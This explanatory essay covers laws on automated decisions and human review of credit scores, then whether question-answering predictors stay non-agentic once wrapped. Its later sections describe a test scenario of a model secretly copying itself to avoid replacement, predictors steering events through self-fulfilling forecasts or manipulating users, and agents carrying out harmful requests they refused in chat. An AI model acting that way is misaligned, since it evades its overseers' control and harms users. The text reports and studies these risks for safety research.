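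The credit agency SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders and other businesses. Its scoring program is a question-answering model. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

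OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA, and then went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score could itself be a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that it could, provided the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

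Article 22 has three conditions, and the CJEU found that the score met all of them. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. Third, it must affect the person significantly. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

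The judges assessed automation by how SCHUFA produced the score, not by how the bank handled it afterwards. The score is therefore still automated even if a loan officer signs every refusal. The officer's behaviour matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

### The gap between the agency and the bank

SCHUFA argued that its score only helped prepare the bank's decision. The CJEU rejected this view because it would have left OQ unable to get an explanation of her score. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have, if its refusal was also automated, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Under SCHUFA's view, companies could also have avoided Article 22 by splitting the scoring and the decision between them.

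Formally, SCHUFA only proposed an outcome, and the bank chose it, authorised it and carried it out. The judges in effect found that SCHUFA made the choice, because the bank almost always refused applicants whose score was too low. The hurried clerk in the invoice example likewise left the choice to the model.

The judgment reaches beyond credit agencies. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* reads it as covering any data provider whose automated output plays a determining role in a client's choice, even if other factors also count. However, the judges set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Suppose one bank refuses everyone below a certain score, while another treats the same score as one factor among ten. The same calculation is a decision about the first bank's customers but probably only information about the second's. The legal status of SCHUFA's model therefore depends partly on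 what the banks do, so SCHUFA can't settle it by designing the model only to predict.

Credit scoring can still be legal under the exceptions. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scores. Its judges had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated how scores were used but not how they were calculated.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

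The UK has since replaced its own version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was based on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The new articles have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

British organisations can now make most solely automated decisions without qualifying for one of the EU's three exceptions. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. When a solely automated decision is significant, the organisation must tell the people affected, let them respond to the decision and contest it, and have a human intervene on request. The main effect of adding a human reviewer is therefore that a company no longer has to provide these safeguards.

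The act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers can issue regulations that say what does or doesn't qualify. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposed a detailed reading in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect,
- be able to influence the outcome,
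- have the discretion and authority to change it,
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and
- take the relevant data into account.

The reviewer should do this for every person, so checking a sample doesn't make the other decisions human. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because it happens long before any particular case. By this standard, a manager who switched on an auto-accept rule months ago is not meaningfully involved in what the software decides today. The ICO makes an exception for simple rules, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, where the software only applies a choice that a person has already made. A rule that acts on a credit score would probably not qualify, because the score is an evaluation of the applicant.

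A much weaker test applies to the UK's intelligence services. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision that a human could reject at an approval prompt would therefore not count as entirely automated, even if nobody read the prompt.

### Replacing human decisions in California

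The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) adopted rules in July 2025 that cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions. Technology does this when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

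An earlier CPPA draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. That was close to the SCHUFA judgment, because the rules would still have covered a score that a careful reviewer relied on heavily. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency narrowed the definition to focus on riskier uses, simplify compliance and match other jurisdictions more closely.

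Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They will have to notify people before using it, explain its logic on request, and let them opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a human instead. (The state's privacy act exempts some data that federal financial laws already cover, so part of a real lender's files may fall outside the rules.)

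### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not a decision is automated. It covers all high-risk AI systems, including most systems for assessing people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to act on.

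Awareness is a modest aim, since reminding people to verify each instruction did not significantly reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator study. But a company can't avoid Article 14 by adding a reviewer, as it can with the other tests.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to credit assessment. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, July 2026) amended the AI Act. According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, to 2 December 2027.

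### A clerk who accepts 98% of scores

Suppose a bank clerk handles 1,000 loan applications. For each one, the screen shows a score from an outside agency and a recommendation to approve or refuse. The clerk follows 980 of the recommendations, spends about five seconds on each application, and rarely opens the applicant's file. She has full authority to disagree. Suppose also that each law in the table covers the bank and its data.

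| Test | Result for the clerk's decisions | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | The score is itself a decision if a low one nearly always leads to refusal | Applies |
| UK, meaningful human involvement | Mostly solely automated | Applies |
| California, substantial replacement | The software substantially replaces the clerk | Compliance due on 1 January 2027 |
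| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No ruling on who decided, but the oversight looks ineffective | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

The 98% figure isn't enough to decide the EU case. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants have low scores. If the clerk used all 20 of her disagreements to approve people in this group, the bank refused only 80 of the 100. If she disagreed only with recommendations to approve, it refused all 100. A refusal rate of 100% clearly fits the finding in OQ's case, but a rate of 80% might not. The five seconds matter less, because the CJEU inferred the bank's reliance from its refusals, not from the time spent on each file.

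In the UK and California, the clerk's five-second reviews matter more than her 98% agreement rate. A clerk who agreed just as often after reading every file could pass both tests. This clerk has the authority that both tests require, but she can't weigh an applicant's circumstances without opening the file. The few cases in which she did open it may count as human decisions, so the bank could owe safeguards only to the other applicants.

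The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a very similar case in recruitment. A manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review all the scores but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person issued them.

Such cases seem to be common. Most employers who spoke to the ICO thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making solely automated decisions. Managers usually gave the highest-scoring candidates real attention but were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers. This is the opposite of what the safeguard is for, because wrongly rejected candidates need careful review more than successful candidates do.

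### Green's objection to human oversight

All these tests assume that a properly involved reviewer makes a decision safer. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Green concludes that requiring their oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable without correcting it, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the reviewer.

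The claim about ability is too broad, since the measured share of errors that reviewers catch varies widely with the reviewer, the task and the information on the screen. The claim about legitimacy is stronger, because a rule that exempts systems with a human reviewer gives companies a reason to add one even if the reviewer catches no errors.

Critics of California's narrower definition made the same point. In the CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarises public comments and the agency's replies, some warned that businesses would use minimal human involvement to keep influential systems outside the rules. They said businesses had already avoided New York City's law on hiring algorithms this way. The CPPA replied that a company that uses the technology without real human involvement remains covered, whatever it declares.

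The SCHUFA judgment is less open to Green's objection, because a credit agency gains no legal advantage if a bank has a clerk review its scores and the clerk nearly always follows them. Courts can also reject attempts to shift blame, as a US judge did in holding the government responsible for ChatGPT's answers about humanities grants.

Green proposes requiring evidence before deployment. A public agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public would then have a say before it could go ahead. A bank could do something similar by giving its clerks a few hundred old applications with known errors to review at their normal pace, and counting how many errors they catch. The clerks would probably do better than in their daily work, because they would know they were being tested and would see more errors than usual, so a poor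 result would be hard to dismiss. None of the four laws sets a minimum catch rate.

Another response is to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time", as some critics of California's rule wanted it to do. The CPPA declined, reasoning that the duty to analyse the output already includes taking the time to do so. That interpretation counts against the clerk, but a business that reads only the rule won't find it.

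Giving clerks more time is also expensive. At five seconds each, 1,000 applications take less than an hour and a half, while at five minutes each they take 83 hours. A bank that won't pay for those hours could automate the decisions openly, which UK law allows, and spend the money on handling complaints well. Extra time helps only if the file contains something that could reveal the mistake. If the agency keeps the factors behind its scores secret, as SCHUFA did, the clerk may be unable to tell that a low score came from somebody else's unpaid bill.

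Organisations can also log how often reviewers override the model. The ICO warned in 2019 that reviewers should not routinely apply a system's recommendations, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). In its draft guidance, the ICO now asks organisations to record how a human was involved in each decision. An override rate can sometimes show that a reviewer is missing most errors, though it can't show that a reviewer is careful. Reviewers override the wrong recommendations they catch, so the share of errors they catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the model's error rate.

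The clerk overrides 2% of recommendations. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, she catches at most a fifth of the errors. If 1% are wrong, she could be catching all of the errors or none. The bank therefore needs both the log and an estimate of the error rate, which a blind second review of a sample could provide.

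## Whether a model trained only to predict stays non-agentic in use

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the group had neglected a safer design, in which AI is a tool that works out an answer and displays it, and people do the acting. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can look at another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone, since it has no goal that a trick would serve.

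Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs that differ only in the last step. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, such as profit. A tool then summarises the result for the user, including the action's other effects and which other actions scored well, while an agent carries out the action. He pointed out that programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, so they can make a program report its result without acting on it. But anyone who controls the program can also make it carry out the action.

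### Why people convert tools into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will choose agent AIs over tool AIs for both economic and technical reasons.

The economic argument is that a person who approves every action becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a model takes two seconds to assess an invoice and a clerk takes 90 seconds to review the result. An instantaneous model would make the process only about 2% faster, while removing the clerk would make it 46 times as fast. Firms that remove the clerk then put pressure on firms that don't. Branwen adds that people seldom want advice for its own sake, as when drivers want directions only so that they can arrive.

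A person's involvement may also eventually stop improving the results. According to Branwen, players in advanced chess, who play with the help of chess programs, at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

The economic claim fits the recent history of coding agents, since Claude Code now starts most sessions without approval prompts. The claim is weaker where speed matters little. A company that considers one merger a year gains almost nothing by saving the hour its directors spend reading a forecast. Branwen also accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change in some fields.

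Branwen's technical claim is that agents will also give better answers. A system that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. For example, a trial that researchers may stop as soon as the result is clear often needs only a fraction of the participants in a trial of fixed size. Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always do nothing but answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

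Branwen's technical claim is a weaker argument against question-answering models than it seems, because many of the examples are choices made inside the computer. One is attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Ordinary chatbots already use attention, and it changes nothing outside the conversation. The claim is stronger when a better answer requires new facts from the world. Even then, a predictor can estimate which experiment would be most informative, and a person can run it. This takes longer, which means that much of the technical disadvantage is the same as the economic one.

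### A few lines of code that add a goal

Converting a predictor into an agent takes very little programming. Call the predictor Q, and let Q(outcome | action) be the probability it gives for an outcome if somebody takes a certain action. The user supplies the value V of the outcome and the cost of each action. The wrapper does the rest:

```
for each available action:
    score = V × Q(outcome | action) − cost of the action
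carry out the action with the highest score
```

Suppose a firm's delivery is running late, and getting it on time would be worth €1,000. The firm can wait, reorder from another supplier, or send a courier. The last column shows the scores if on-time delivery were worth €3,000 instead.

| Action | Chance of arriving on time | Cost | Score at €1,000 | Score at €3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 55% | €0 | 550 | 1,650 |
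| Reorder | 80% | €200 | 600 | 2,200 |
| Courier | 95% | €500 | 450 | 2,350 |

The wrapper waits if the delivery is worth less than €800, reorders if it is worth between €800 and €2,000, and sends the courier if it is worth more. It therefore reorders at €1,000 and sends the courier at €3,000, though the predictor gives the same three probabilities at every value. The goal is in the wrapper, as the value and costs that the user typed in.

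The predictor and wrapper together nevertheless form an agent in the goal sense. If the couriers went on strike, the predicted 95% would fall and the wrapper would pick a different action, so the system adapts to what its actions achieve. It is also an agent in the action sense if the program's last line places the order, but it is again a tool in Karnofsky's sense if that line only displays the chosen action.

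The wrapper has to query the predictor about the effect of acting, and it is easy to write the wrong query. Here it needs the probability of an on-time delivery if the firm sends a courier now, which statisticians write with the word "do", as in Q(on time | do(send courier)). Suppose the firm has mostly called couriers for parcels that were already at risk of arriving late, so that only 70% of its past courier deliveries arrived on time. If the query were about typical courier deliveries, the predictor would correctly return 70%. At a value of €3,000, the courier would then score 1,600 and come last.

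Picking the action with the highest score also favours actions whose chances the predictor has overrated. At €3,000 the courier beats reordering by 150, equivalent to 5 percentage points of probability. If the predictor overrates the courier's chances by more than that, the wrapper makes the wrong choice. With a thousand possible actions instead of three, the highest-scoring one will often be overrated. A predictor can therefore be accurate on average but much less accurate about the actions the wrapper carries out.

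The scores also cover only what the user included. The score is still 2,350 even if the courier has to drop a hospital's order to come. A person reading a summary of the kind Karnofsky described might notice the problem, but the wrapper has nowhere to record it.

### Scientist AI

In the delivery example, the predictor has no goals and the wrapper supplies one. A very capable predictor might also acquire goals during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design to prevent this, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It is intended to help scientists, check actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

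*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training that would be needed. Ordinary language models learn to continue text as people would, including text in which people deceive others or defend their own interests. Scientist AI would instead learn from data in which most text is relabelled as a record of what somebody said. For example, a web page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes the fact that the Flat Earth Society made this claim, and the model has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope the model will treat expressions of goals as evidence about the people who wrote them rather than as patterns to imitate.

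Training penalises the model for departing from the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with broad assumptions and updating them on all of the data. It must never reward or select a version of the model because of the effects its answers have once people use them. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training.

The rule forbids some ordinary commercial practices. A company would break it by testing two versions on customers and keeping the one that led to more sales. It would also break it by keeping the version whose forecasts proved more accurate in use, because a forecast can become accurate by influencing events. The company may record what happened after a forecast and add it to the data for a later model, but only as one more observation.

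The wrapper supplies any agency that users need, and it must choose between outputs by explicit rules that people can audit. It includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate the chance of a specified harm with and without the answer being released. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set proportion. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the odds would roughly double, and a guardrail that allowed an increase of only 50% would block it.

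The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny for serious harms, because these would require many wrong safety estimates that fit together. In their example, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

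They stress that this number is only an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and errors with a common cause, such as a blind spot about one kind of manipulation, would occur together far more often. Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly for a real model, and the paper lists requirements for relabelling the data but gives no algorithm. The theorem is best read as stating what a developer would have to establish before calling such a predictor safe.

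It also covers only dangers that arise inside the predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". The delivery wrapper would be such a system even if its predictor met every requirement.

One of the main intended uses puts the predictor inside an agentic system from the start. In the invited conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio proposes using such predictors to reject dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted agents. Here the predictor can veto actions but doesn't propose them, which is a much safer role than in the delivery example. It may still miss a harmful action if the agent is considerably more capable than the predictor.

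### Forecasts that change the outcome

A predictor can influence the world even without a wrapper. Suppose it publishes the probability that a bank will fail this week. If the published figure is 20% or lower, depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance of failure is 2%. If the figure is higher, they rush to withdraw, and the chance is 90%. Forecasts of 2% and 90% would both be accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, yet the choice largely determines whether the bank survives. Researchers call this performative prediction, which is also the title of a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

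Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate, because publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose the government rescues a bank whenever the published chance of its failure is above 20%. The true chance is 5% with a rescue and 60% without one. Any published figure above 20% is then too high, and any other figure is too low.

The 2025 proposal deals with this by having the predictor answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues give the example of election forecasts, which could otherwise influence the vote they predict. Answering this way prevents the predictor from picking a forecast for its effect, but people still read the forecast and react, which can make it inaccurate. In the rescue example, if the chance of failure without any forecast is 60%, the predictor publishes 60%, the government steps in, and the true chance falls to 5%.

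The 2026 paper instead treats publishing a figure as an action with consequences. The predictor estimates what would follow from each possible figure, and the wrapper looks for one that would stay accurate after publication. If several would, it picks one by a stated rule, such as the lowest risk of harm, which gives 2% for the bank run. If none would, it can publish the figure that comes closest. In the rescue example, that figure is just above 20%, which triggers the rescue and so turns out about 15 points too high. An auditor could at least read the rule that produced the figure. But the wrapper has in effect made a decision about the bank, although the user only asked for a probability.

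Bengio and colleagues explore whether a predictor could use such forecasts to steer events towards a goal. In their example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals whatever chance the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so the predictor could choose forecasts that push the number towards any target.

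Full consequence-invariance would rule out most of this. Up and down are interchangeable in the example, so the predictor's bias at any positive number must mirror its bias at the corresponding negative number. It can't home in on +5, because that would require treating +5 and −5 differently, but it could still home in on zero, which is its own negative. The protection depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, which the paper leaves open.

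### Objections to a disinterested predictor

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that a question-answering model in a world that persists is already an agent, and that its actions are the text it outputs. If its aim is to minimise future errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

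Bengio and colleagues reply that training creates such a tendency only if it rewards the effects of the model's answers. Their training uses a dataset fixed in advance, so it wouldn't reward a predictor for making users' questions easier. This is a good reply for models whose training doesn't reward the effects of their answers, but it doesn't cover today's chatbots. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and a rating is an effect of the answer.

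The blog post *Tools want to become agents* raises a different objection. The best plan for reaching almost any goal makes good use of the most capable resource available, which may be the AI itself. A tool that has to find the best plan might therefore recommend that its owner turn it into an agent, or arrange things so that people consult it often and always follow its advice. The recommendation could be honest. For the firm with the late delivery, "let the software handle all deliveries from now on" may well score higher than any of the three options in the table.

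This objection applies to systems that propose plans. A predictor that only gives probabilities for actions on a user's list can't add itself to the list. But listing the options is often the hardest part of a problem, so many users will want a system that does it for them.

A predictor might also contain information that its answers don't reveal, a problem that researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI would have to express its intermediate reasoning as statements in ordinary language and estimate a probability for each. Training penalises conflicts between these estimates, which a false explanation would tend to create. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, since the model could hold beliefs internally that it never puts into words.

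A predictor and anybody who acts on its answers together form an agent, but the predictor's training still affects the risk. Suppose one user follows a model's advice and another always does the opposite. A model with a goal would have to give them different answers to bring about the same result, whereas a disinterested predictor gives both the same probabilities, except where the forecast itself changes the outcome. If the firm lowers the value of an on-time delivery or switches the wrapper off, nothing in the predictor works against that decision. Wrapping the predictor doesn't remove this advantage, which is a strong reason to want a disinterested predictor even if people will build agents with it.

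### Safe answers and safe actions

Developers and researchers often test a language model's safety by describing a situation and asking the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a wrapper.

One of their examples is a model whose company plans to replace it. The test question states plainly that the replacement is due tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent would instead receive a stream of office chat, documents and emails that mentioned the replacement among plans for lunch, and nobody would point out that a moral choice was involved.

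The agent can also combine many small steps, each of which may look harmless, and adjust them as results come in, rather than only answering "yes" or "no". The wrapper adds planning prompts and stored notes, which change the text the model works from. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a safe answer predicts safe conduct only if the model's behaviour stays the same through all these changes, an assumption they call scaffold-generalisation.

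Several studies suggest that a model's good behaviour in chat often doesn't carry over to use as an agent. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out when run as agents in a wrapper, even without a trick to get around their safety training. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with agents that use a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a badly behaved model standard training with human feedback. Its behaviour then looked good in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

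Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe this evidence as preliminary, and it is unclear how large the difference usually is. But the evidence is good enough to reject a safety claim based only on chat tests. A model that gives dangerous answers is still worrying to put in a wrapper.

A developer can also train and test the model inside a wrapper, which should help. But customers with programmatic access can put the model into many other wrappers, few of which the developer controls. A model that behaves well in the developer's own wrapper may not behave well in one that a customer writes later.

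The same difficulty affects a pure predictor, although it has no conduct to test. Its developer can show that it is accurate on a large set of typical questions, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions. A wrapper that searches thousands of actions for the highest score efficiently finds those questions. The firm can check for this by looking only at the actions the wrapper chose. If the firm sent 100 couriers, each with a forecast 95% chance of arriving on time, and only 80 did, the wrapper is probably selecting the predictor's overestimates, however accurate the predictor was on the developer's test.

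### What a developer can withhold

A developer who wants a model to only answer questions can make it harder to wrap. The mildest measure is to withhold tool calls, either by leaving them out of training or by refusing requests that contain a list of tools. This stops customers from using the model in ready-made products that depend on the tool-call format, but they can still write a loop that reads the model's text, like Willison's. It wouldn't affect the delivery wrapper, which uses only a number from the model.

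Withholding programmatic access restricts use further. If people can use the model only through a web page or an app, a company can't easily build it into its accounting software, and a loop can't send it thousands of questions an hour. A script can still type into the web page and read the replies, but it breaks when the page changes, and the model's developer can look for such scripts and close the accounts that run them.

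This measure also blocks harmless uses, such as showing risk scores in a hospital's patient records. It fails if customers can easily switch to another company's model, as OpenClaw users can.

A developer can also give programs partial access to the model by limiting the number or subject of the questions they send. A limit on the number of questions stops a wrapper that compares thousands of actions, but a limit low enough to stop the delivery wrapper, which sends three questions, would make the model nearly useless for everyone else. A guardrail is more precise because it can block particular answers that would make a specified harm more likely, but somebody has to specify the harm in advance.

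All of these limits depend on withholding the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, connect it to any program and train it further on tool calls. They can also leave out the guardrail, since in Bengio's design it is part of the wrapper, not the predictor. The developer can't see what they do or take the copies back. Keeping the weights private prevents all of this and lets the developer cut off a customer who misuses the model. But customers with programmatic access can still wrap the model, and most of the agents in earlier sections run on models whose weights are private.

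A manager who has only the web page can still do by hand what the wrapper does. The manager can ask the model for the three delivery probabilities, work out the scores on paper and phone the courier. Fall played the same role for GPT-4.
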